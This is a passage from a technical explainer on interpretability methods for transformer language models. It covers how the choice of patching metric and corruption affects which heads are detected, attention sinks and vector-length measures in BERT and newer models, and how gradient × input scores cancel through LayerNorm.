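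Zhang and Nanda tried to find these heads again by patching one head at a time over 500 prompts. They corrupted the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" (so that "John" becomes the right answer) or by adding noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table shows how many of the two negative name movers they detected.

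| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Scoring by probability misses head 11.10 under token replacement. After the replacement, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. A patch can't push a probability below zero, so no head can score lower than −0.03. The average effect was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the detection threshold at −0.027. A negative head therefore had to remove nearly all of the remaining probability to be detected, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. With noise, "Mary" kept a probability of 0.13, so a patch could lower it further.

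The problem was worse when Zhang and Nanda used a stronger corruption, replacing all the names with unrelated ones. The probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. They could then detect neither negative head using probability, though they still could using the logit difference.

Softmax causes this floor. A fall from 3% to 1% is only −0.02 in probability but −1.1 in log-probability, and neither the log-probability nor the logit difference has a lower limit. This also helps explain why the KL score, an average of log-probabilities, did better in the table. But the KL score isn't reliable here either. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", KL divergence and probability missed both negative heads, whether they used replacement or noise, and only the logit difference found them.

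A near-zero baseline probability can also exaggerate effects. For arithmetic problems, Stolfo and colleagues used a score that divides the change in probability by the probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak this score produces in GPT-J and traced it mostly to the tiny denominator.

### How much depends on the corruption

The corruption method also changed the results, so not every discrepancy between two patching studies comes from the score. Switching from logit difference to probability multiplies the factual recall ratio by 3.5 with token replacement and by 2.3 with noise. Switching from noise to token replacement multiplies it by 2.5 under probability and by 1.6 under logit difference. The score therefore had the larger influence on which token position stood out.

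The type of corruption strongly affected which layers stood out. With noise, the effects at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. With token replacement, that peak was only a fifth to a half as high for both scores.

The corruption also mattered more in the "greater-than" task, where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Noise and token replacement mostly identified different heads. With token replacement, all three scores identified heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, and probability missed only two of the heads identified by logit difference.

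Part of the problem is that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. On clean prompts in the name task, the name movers put 58% of their attention on "Mary". Replacing the second "John" swaps the roles of the two names, but noise splits the attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Probability and KL divergence both flagged the head as negative, and the logit difference also gave it a negative effect, though a smaller one, so changing the score does not correct the error. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where possible, together with the logit difference.

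The choice of word to corrupt also matters. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three, except that token replacement scored by probability found only head 9.9.

### Why KL divergence has no gradient at the clean run

Large models have too many components to patch one by one, so researchers often estimate the effects of patching from gradients. Attribution patching, the usual method, multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the score. For noising, it takes that gradient at the clean run, which causes a problem for KL divergence.

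Let $p$ be the clean output distribution, held fixed, and let $q$ be the distribution the model produces as its activations change. Since $\log q_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$,

$$D(p \parallel q) = \text{constant} - \sum_i p_i z_i + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i.$$

At the clean run, $q = p$, so all these derivatives are zero. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to every internal activation is also zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero at the clean run, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient must be zero. Attribution patching with KL divergence would therefore give every component a score of zero, so the paper uses task-specific scores such as the logit difference instead.

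The true effects are not zero, of course. If a patch changes the logits by small amounts $\delta_i$, the KL divergence rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i\delta_i,$$

which is half the variance of the logit changes under the clean distribution. Halving a small change therefore quarters its KL score, and reversing the sign of every $\delta_i$ leaves the approximation unchanged. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose adding the second-order term to attribution patching, at the cost of one more backward pass. For a logit difference this is a correction, but for KL divergence at the clean run it would be the leading term.

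The other remedy is to average gradients over several inputs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, in the manner of Integrated Gradients. Most of these blends don't produce the clean output, so the gradient is no longer zero. They tested this on GPT-2 small by selecting connections between components, corrupting all the others, and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. In a task where the model has to name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, averaging gradients of KL divergence found a circuit of 2,000 connections that fully preserved performance, while ordinary attribution patching with the task's own score preserved about half of it.

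Hanna and colleagues caution that the KL-based circuit might have done well partly by leaving out heads that lower the right answer's score, since circuits built from actual patching effects did not perform as well on this task either.

The number of blends can also change the result. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used KL divergence with averaged gradients to study an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model. Its main measure, a difference in attribution similarity, was 0.06 with one blend, 0.10 with two or three, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven.

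None of this affects KL divergence as a score for actual patches. In denoising, the gradient is usually usable too, because the model starts from the corrupted run, where $q$ differs from $p$. But KL scores have another weakness when a model is almost certain of its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports this in a model trained by reinforcement learning, where KL effects depended strongly and irregularly on how concentrated the answer distribution was. The paper used gradient-based measures in such cases.

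### When the logit difference misleads

One advantage of the logit difference is that components' contributions to it add up, apart from the final normalization. In the name task, it also excludes the effect of a head that makes every name more likely. Such a head affects the probability of "Mary" but does not help choose between Mary and John.

But the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit went up or because the wrong answer's went down. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the second is a particular risk in denoising, where the model starts out confident in the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model makes its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and improves the score. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model until both answers are equally unlikely brings the difference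 to 0, which counts as 50% recovery. The probability of the right answer would still be close to zero, so probability describes this case better. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately.

Negative heads cause a different problem when researchers test a whole circuit. A circuit that includes half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that circuits can even recover more than the full model's logit difference. KL divergence penalizes deviations in both directions, which is one reason Conmy and colleagues recommended it in 2023 for automated circuit searches. But it also responds to changes in the output that are unrelated to the task.

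Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. Agreement between scores is stronger evidence than any single score, and the two researchers trust the logit difference most when scores disagree. When exploring a model, they want at least one score that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, so that partial contributions show up. But accuracy can be a good choice for confirming a proposed circuit, because the question is then whether the model still gets the answer right.

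### Tests on newer models

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, plotted both logits and probabilities for multiple-choice questions in models from the Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They moved the correct answer from one letter to another and patched hidden states between the two versions of each question. In Olmo 7B Instruct, the results suggested that layer 24 mainly determines which letter the model predicts.

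Wiegreffe and colleagues also multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the unembedding matrix, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Layer 31, the last one, raised the logits of all tokens without affecting the probabilities. From raw logits alone, this could have looked like a late boost to the right answer. A logit difference between two letters would also have cancelled the increase, so this result counts only against raw logits. They keep both logits and probabilities as scores. Logits reveal components that push an option down, while probabilities show how an answer ranks against the whole vocabulary and are easier to compare between models.

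With four answer options, it is less obvious which wrong answer's logit to subtract. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measured the change in the right answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options. This was meant to count components that help by lowering the logits of the wrong options.

The normalized logit difference is still common and still reveals negative effects. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used it to study how Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B choose between two software tools. In both models, patching a component in the last layer moved the logit difference in the wrong direction by about 24% of its original size.

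Direct comparisons with KL divergence have mostly found little difference. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) looked for the circuits through which steering vectors change whether a model refuses a request. Plain KL divergence from the corrupted output can reward a connection for moving the output somewhere unrelated to either run. The paper therefore subtracted the divergence from the clean output:

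$$D(P_{co} \parallel Q) - D(P_{cl} \parallel Q) = \text{constant} + \sum_i \big(p_{cl}(i) - p_{co}(i)\big)\,z_i,$$

where $Q$ is the output being scored and $z_i$ are its logits. The paper found only marginal differences between this score and the logit difference. The right-hand side, which follows from the definition of KL divergence, shows why one would expect that. The softmax denominator cancels, and what remains is a weighted logit difference over the whole vocabulary. If the clean run were certain of one answer and the corrupted run of another, it would equal the ordinary logit difference plus a constant.

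*Weight Patching* (2026) also found little difference between scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on a task about capitals, heatmaps of important heads and neurons looked nearly identical whether the score was KL divergence or the similarity of an internal vector to a reference vector. The comparison was visual and covered only one task, and neither study tested plain probability, which had caused the most trouble in GPT-2.

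Other choices can matter far more than the score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined circuits for the greater-than task in a Llama instruct model. Changing the patching method and taking the median over examples instead of the sum produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit, where 1 means identical. Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Even repeated searches on the same kind of input selected different connections, but the circuits were largely interchangeable in what they computed.

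## Attention weights and what BERT takes from each token

Like the softmax at a model's output, the softmax inside each attention head can mislead. It produces the attention weights, which researchers have often read as the amount a head takes from each token. In BERT, this reading suggested, oddly, that many heads took most of their information from a marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers got a different result when they measured one step later, after the head had multiplied the weights by the value vectors.

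### Heavy attention to the separator token

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 144 attention heads, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens each. BERT's input format adds a special token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators got more than half of the attention, compared with the 1/64 they would get if a head spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found a similar pattern in BERT models fine-tuned for various tasks, with earlier layers attending to the start token and later ones to the separator.

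Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. They noticed that heads with a clear function attend to the separator when that function does not apply. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. They doubted that the separator collects a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read, because at the separator's own position, heads put over 90% of their attention on the two separators instead of on the paragraph.

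Softmax makes the attention weights in a BERT head sum to one, so the head can't set them all to zero. If it spreads its weight evenly, it adds the average of all the value vectors, which is usually not zero. To add almost nothing, it can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for the separator become very small, so changing those weights a little should hardly affect BERT's predictions. But this estimate treats each weight as if it could change alone. In the network, the softmax redistributes any weight taken from the separator to other tokens, which may matter a great deal. Gradients with respect to the attention scores, before the softmax, would include this redistribution.

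### Multiplying each weight by a vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked at what the head actually adds up. Its output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, $x_j$ is that token's vector, and $f$ combines the head's value and output transformations. Token $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, so they used its length, $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$, to measure how much the head takes from the token. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.5 scores 0.4. A token with a weight of only 0.1 but a vector of length 6 scores 0.6.

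The formula also accounts for the small gradients. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, the gradient with respect to $\alpha_{ij}$ is the dot product $g_i \cdot f(x_j)$. This product is small when $f(x_j)$ is short, unless $g_i$ is very large.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had released. As before, the separator, the start token and punctuation received large shares of the attention weight. Measured by $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$, however, these tokens contributed little, and ordinary words contributed most. This was possible because the lengths $\lVert f(x)\rVert$ varied enough, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head with the widest relative spread.

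The weights and lengths tended to offset each other, but mainly for the special tokens and punctuation:

| Token | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start token | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

A token's transformed vector is the same whichever position attends to it, so the correlation for the separator must come from differences between heads, between passages and between the two separators. Averages for each head show that most heads that attend strongly to the separator also give it a short vector. This supports the no-op explanation, since a large weight on a short vector adds little.

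For ordinary words, the weights were not systematically too high or too low, but word frequency had a strong effect that they didn't capture. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mostly by giving them shorter vectors, which an analysis of weights can't detect.

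Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure by matching words between German sentences and their English translations. They trained transformers to translate German into English, paired each English word with the German word that had either the largest attention weight or the largest $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$, and compared the pairs with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. The end-of-sentence token caused part of the difference, because it often had a large weight but a short vector.

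These figures pair a German word with the English word the model has just read. Earlier work paired it with the English word the model was about to produce, which gave best-layer error rates of 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with lengths. Changing the English word therefore lowered the best-layer error by 16 to 18 points, compared with 5 or 6 points for using lengths instead of weights.

### Adding the residual connection and LayerNorm

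An attention head's output is only part of what reaches the next block. BERT adds the outputs of all the heads to the token's existing vector through the residual connection, then applies LayerNorm to the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the length measure to this whole attention block. They split the block's output into a part from the other tokens (the context) and a part from the token itself, and computed

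$$\text{context share} = \frac{\lVert\text{context part}\rVert}{\lVert\text{context part}\rVert + \lVert\text{own part}\rVert}.$$

The average share fell as they included more of the block. RoBERTa is a later model with nearly the same architecture as BERT.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
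| The same, plus the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The sequences averaged 122 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give 99.2% of it to other tokens, which makes the first row less striking than it looks. The drop to 85.2% comes partly from the short vectors of special tokens, and probably also from context vectors that point in different directions and partly cancel when summed.

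The residual connection causes by far the largest drop, 63 of the 78 percentage points in BERT-base. LayerNorm accounts only for the last 3.5 points. Even this small step does not come from the normalization factor. To split LayerNorm's output into parts, Kobayashi and colleagues divided each part by the factor from the actual run:

$$\frac{y_j - \mu(y_j)}{\sigma(y)} \odot \gamma, \qquad y = \sum_j y_j.$$

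Layer normalization divides the context part and the token's own part by the same $\sigma(y)$, so the division doesn't change the context share. Only the centring and the learned scale $\gamma$ can change it. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the change to $\gamma$, which shrinks the attention output more than the token's existing vector.

The residual connection brings the context share below half because the attention output is much shorter than the existing vector. If the two were equally long, the share would be about half. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that the value and output transformations shrink a typical vector to 0.88 times its length in BERT-base, and the large weights on short vectors reduce the output further. In very small BERT models, the transformations lengthen vectors instead, and the context share is higher, at 37% in BERT-tiny compared with 15% in BERT-large.

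The low share might explain why other researchers were able to remove or overwrite the attention patterns of many heads with little loss in performance. But it doesn't mean that BERT makes little use of context. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the existing vector contains context from earlier layers, which the ratio counts as the token's own. The 18.8% is therefore the share that one attention block adds, averaged over tokens and layers. If these shares compounded, which is only a rough guide for vectors, twelve blocks that each preserved 81% would leave about 8% of the original token.

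### Feed-forward blocks and the learned scale

LayerNorm has a larger effect after the feed-forward block, or MLP. Each position's vector is already a mixture of several tokens when it reaches this block, and the block can strengthen some parts of the mixture more than others. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) tracked this by computing how much each token contributed to every other token before and after each step. They used Integrated Gradients to divide the output of the block's nonlinear function among the tokens. They measured change as one minus the rank correlation between the contributions before and after a step, so zero means that the ranking stayed the same.

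The feed-forward block changed the map by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The residual connection and LayerNorm then undid much of this change. The residual connection did so by adding back the old vector, which was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output in most layers.

LayerNorm's $\gamma$ tended to be small in the few entries where the feed-forward outputs had very large values. In the layers where the feed-forward block changed the map most, the correlation between $\gamma$ and the average size of each entry ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT models and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of entries with the smallest $\gamma$, about eight out of 768, the feed-forward block's effect on the map dropped to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. Nearly all of the change in GPT-2 was therefore in entries that the next LayerNorm scales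 down.

These results don't rule out a role for the divisor. The rank correlation compares all pairs of tokens at once, and the divisor differs between positions, so the divisor can change how the tokens rank. The cancellation also has different consequences in the two models. BERT applies LayerNorm to the residual path itself, so the large entries shrink for all later blocks. In GPT-2, the LayerNorm only affects what the next attention block receives, and the large entries stay in the residual stream.

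### Attention sinks in later language models

Xiao and colleagues (2023) described a similar pattern in language models that generate text, and called it an "attention sink". The heavily attended token in these models is usually the first one in the text, which every later position can attend to, just as every position in BERT can attend to a separator. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this standard, 77% of heads had a sink in GPT-2 XL, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. The sinks hardly depend on meaning, since 91% of LLaMA3-8B's heads still had one when the input was a string of random tokens.

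Like BERT's separator, the first token gets large attention weights but has short value vectors. In LLaMA3-8B, its residual stream vector is much longer than those of other tokens because a few entries are enormous, yet its keys and values are much shorter. This is possible because RMSNorm removes the extra length and leaves a vector dominated by those few entries, which the head's value matrix can turn into a short value vector. The attention scores are high because the key points in a direction close to that of most queries. Baroni and colleagues measured what happens to sinks when GPT-2 has no layer normalization.

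*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. Gu and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation by giving models a better place to put unneeded attention. They trained models of about 60 million parameters with an extra learned key in each head, whose value vector they fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, which became a sink in 73% of heads. They then trained models with this vector fixed at nonzero values. As they made it longer, the sink moved back to the first token. At the greatest length in one series, 26% of heads had a sink at the first token and only 1.5% had one at the extra key. The length of a value vector therefore helps determine where the sink forms.

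### Attention without the constraint, or with a gate

If the constraint causes sinks, they should disappear without it. Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid and trained models with and without dividing by the sum.

| Attention weights | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.4% | 3.70 |

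Because the last two rows differ only in the division, they are good evidence that normalization causes the sinks in these models. For models without the division, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their sum only when counting sinks, to make the figures comparable. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid attention without the division reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Sinks were also nearly absent in a model that divided by a sum but allowed negative weights, so the requirement that weights be positive probably matters too.

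In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the softmax but gave each head another way to contribute nothing. They multiplied the head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's vector. A gate near zero turns the head off, whatever its attention weights are. They tried several versions of the gate in models with 15 billion parameters.

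| Gate | Share of attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate gates for each head and output entry | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 7.3% |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Gates on the value vectors | 29.7% |
| Gates that don't depend on the input | 36.4% |
| Gates that can't fall below 0.5 | 45.1% |

Three kinds of gate fail to remove attention sinks. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 can't turn a head off, and the sink remains almost as strong as without a gate. A gate shared across heads can't turn off one head while leaving the others on. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that receives attention, so it can't turn a head off for one query and leave it on for another. Sinks thus seem to form because softmax forces attention weights to sum to one and the model has no other way to turn a head off.

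In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved this for a simple task. When a trigger token appears, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. At every other position, it must output zero. To get close to zero without a sink, a single softmax layer would have to make the ordinary tokens' value vectors nearly zero, but it needs those vectors to compute the average at the trigger. It can do both only by putting nearly all the weight on the start token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one such position. Attention that replaces the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, can solve the task exactly with no sink.

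The task is artificial, but some attention heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on code but mostly attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

Some newer models build the off switch into the softmax. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the version in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, which adds a learned number $s$ to the softmax:

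$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^s + \sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This acts like an extra token with a score of $s$ and a value of zero. The weights on the real tokens can sum to less than one, and the first token no longer has to serve as the sink. Miller's earlier proposal (2023), which *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) calls "off-by-one" attention, adds a fixed constant to the denominator instead.

Both changes affect how researchers should read attention weights. With the extra term, adding the same constant to every real token's score changes the weights, and a low total weight means that a head is nearly off. In a gated model, the weights always sum to one, so they don't show whether the head is on, and a measure like $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$ has to include the gate.

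### Vector length as a stand-in for influence

A long vector doesn't necessarily affect the model's output, because it may point in a direction that has little effect in later layers, or another contribution may cancel it. A short vector does limit the effect of a small change in the attention weight, because the dot product $g_i \cdot f(x_j)$ is at most $\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. The finding that BERT takes little from the separator is therefore more reliable than a ranking of ordinary words by vector length.

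*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes a more direct measure, Value Zeroing. It sets one token's value vectors in a layer to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much another token's output from that layer changes direction. Unlike the length measures, it includes the feed-forward block, and it recomputes LayerNorm after the change.

The paper compared several measures on sentences where BERT had to choose a word that agreed in number with another, such as "do" or "does" in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne". It combined each measure's scores across layers and compared them with the drop in the correct word's probability when a token was missing from the input.

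| Measure | Rank correlation, pre-trained BERT | Rank correlation, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Lengths with residual connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Lengths with residual connection and LayerNorm | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Lengths did better than attention weights, but they did worse when the calculation included more of the attention block, even though it then described the block more completely. Value Zeroing did best, but its correlations are still low. All these figures depend on how the paper combined the layers, so they don't show which measure best describes a single layer.

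A sink also keeps attention weight away from the other tokens, a role that neither vector lengths nor Value Zeroing captures. Gu and colleagues report that removing a learned sink token from a trained model significantly reduces performance. The token's value vectors add little to the output, but without its key, the softmax gives its share of the attention to tokens whose value vectors are not close to zero.

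## Gradient attribution through layer normalization

Attention weights and vector lengths describe what a single head or block takes from each token. To estimate how much a token or component affects the model's final output, researchers often use gradients, computed backwards through every normalizer. Gradient × input, one of the most common gradient scores, sums to nearly zero across each LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Several later methods avoid this by treating the normalization factor as a constant. The scores then add up properly again, but they leave out any effect a component has by changing that factor.

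### Scores that add up to the output

For a function $f$ with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, gradient × input gives each input the score

$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

If $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs are 3 and 4, the output is 10 and the scores are 6 and 4. The scores sum to the output, so each score can be read as a share of the output. Attribution researchers call this property conservation, or completeness, and many require it of any good method.

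Whether gradient × input has this property depends on what happens when all the inputs grow in proportion. By the chain rule,

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{d}{dt}\,f(t\,x)\Big|_{t=1}.$$

If doubling the inputs always doubles the output, as in a linear layer without offsets, the gradient × input scores sum to the output. If $f$ multiplies two quantities that each double when the inputs double, the scores sum to twice the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a query and a key come from the same input. Their product is 180, but gradient × input gives 360. If scaling the inputs has no effect on the output, the scores sum to zero.

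Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, requires conservation at every layer. It starts with the logit and works backwards, dividing each layer's score among that layer's inputs. For a linear layer $y_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the basic rule is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{y_j}\,R(y_j).$$

Each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution. The offset $b_j$ also takes a share, so the input scores sum exactly to the logit only if all offsets are zero. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) suggest setting the offsets to zero to check an implementation.

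For linear layers, this rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) used this connection to examine gradient × input one step at a time, and found that transformers break conservation in layer normalization and the attention heads.

### Why the scores cancel

Scaling the centred input of a LayerNorm leaves its output unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The gradient-times-input scores of its inputs must therefore sum to about zero, whatever the rest of the network does with the output.

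To get the exact amount, let $\tilde{x}$ be the centred vector with $d$ entries, and let $y_j = \tilde{x}_j/\sigma$, leaving out the learned scale and offset. Then

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde{x}_i} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{\sigma} - \frac{\tilde{x}_i\tilde{x}_j}{d\,\sigma^3},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $\tilde{x}_i$ and summing over $i$ gives $y_j\,(1 - \text{Var}[x]/\sigma^2)$. Since $\sigma^2 = \text{Var}[x] + \epsilon$, this leads to the formula that Ali and colleagues prove:

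$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\,\sum_j R(y_j).$$

Centring is linear and preserves the total relevance, so the division causes all of the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$ and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the total remains. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". A much larger $\epsilon$ would prevent it, but only by making the divisor nearly constant, so the layer would hardly normalize.

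The individual scores remain nonzero, but the positive and negative ones cancel. The scores of a model's token embeddings, however, don't have to sum to zero. In a pre-norm model, lengthening the embeddings makes them larger relative to what later blocks add to the residual stream, which changes the stream's direction and hence the logits. The sum measures this change and can be positive or negative. In a transformer that Ali and colleagues trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the output they were supposed to explain.

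### A worked example with two numbers

The two-entry stream $(3, 4)$ from the introduction shows where the negative scores come from. RMSNorm divides it by $r = 3.54$. Suppose the rest of the model uses only the first normalized entry, so the output is $y = x_1/r = 0.849$. For each entry, the table compares two attribution scores with the drop in $y$ when that entry is set to zero and $r$ is recomputed.

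| | First entry (3) | Second entry (4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, factor frozen | +0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Actual drop when set to zero | +0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |

The second entry affects the output only through $r$, which rises when that entry does. Increasing the entry by 1% lowers the output by about 0.0054, as its score of −0.543 implies. The first entry scores less than 0.849 because raising it also raises $r$, which offsets part of the gain.

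With $r$ frozen, the scores attribute the whole output of 0.849 to the first entry, taking the divisor as given. This also matches the effect of removing the first entry, since the output is then zero whatever the divisor is. But the scores don't show that removing the second entry would raise the output to 1.414. Ordinary gradient × input comes close to that effect but underestimates the effect of removing the first entry. Arras and colleagues describe the general trade-off: plain gradients don't simplify the model, but they explain the derivative of the logit rather than the logit itself.

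The same calculation works for a real residual stream. Let $x$ be the sum of component outputs $a_k$, and let $y = w \cdot x/r$ be a logit, where $w$ is the unembedding column with the learned scale folded in. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the gradient score of component $k$ is

$$a_k \cdot \nabla y = \frac{w \cdot a_k}{r} - y\,\frac{a_k \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

The fraction $w \cdot a_k/r$ is the component's direct logit attribution, computed with the normalization factor frozen. The gradient attribution is this fraction minus the whole logit $y$ times the component's share of the stream's squared length. These shares sum to one, so the subtracted terms sum to $y$ and the gradient attributions sum to zero. In the example, the shares are 9/25 and 16/25.

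Compared with freezing the normalization factor, the ordinary gradient subtracts only 1% of the logit from the score of a component that makes up 1% of the squared length. This may be negligible for an important attention head. The two methods differ much more for a component that is long but barely affects the logit directly. Freezing the factor gives it a score near zero, while the ordinary gradient gives it a large score with the opposite sign to the logit.

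### Freezing the factor and the attention weights

Ali and colleagues proposed treating $1/\sigma$ as a constant when computing attribution scores. LayerNorm then becomes multiplication by a fixed matrix, which conserves their total.

They made a similar change to attention heads. Leaving out the value matrix, a head's output at position $j$ is $\sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, so the tokens affect it both directly and through the attention weights $p_{ij}$. When the attention scores $q_{ij}$ and the token vectors both average zero under the attention weights, the input scores sum to

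$$\sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q, x) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The covariance measures whether tokens with higher attention scores also tend to have different vectors. It can add to the total or subtract from it, whereas the loss in LayerNorm is always nearly complete. Treating the attention weights as constants removes the covariance term, but it also gives no score to the queries and keys that determine where a head attends. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to do it. Later papers often call the two rules together CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

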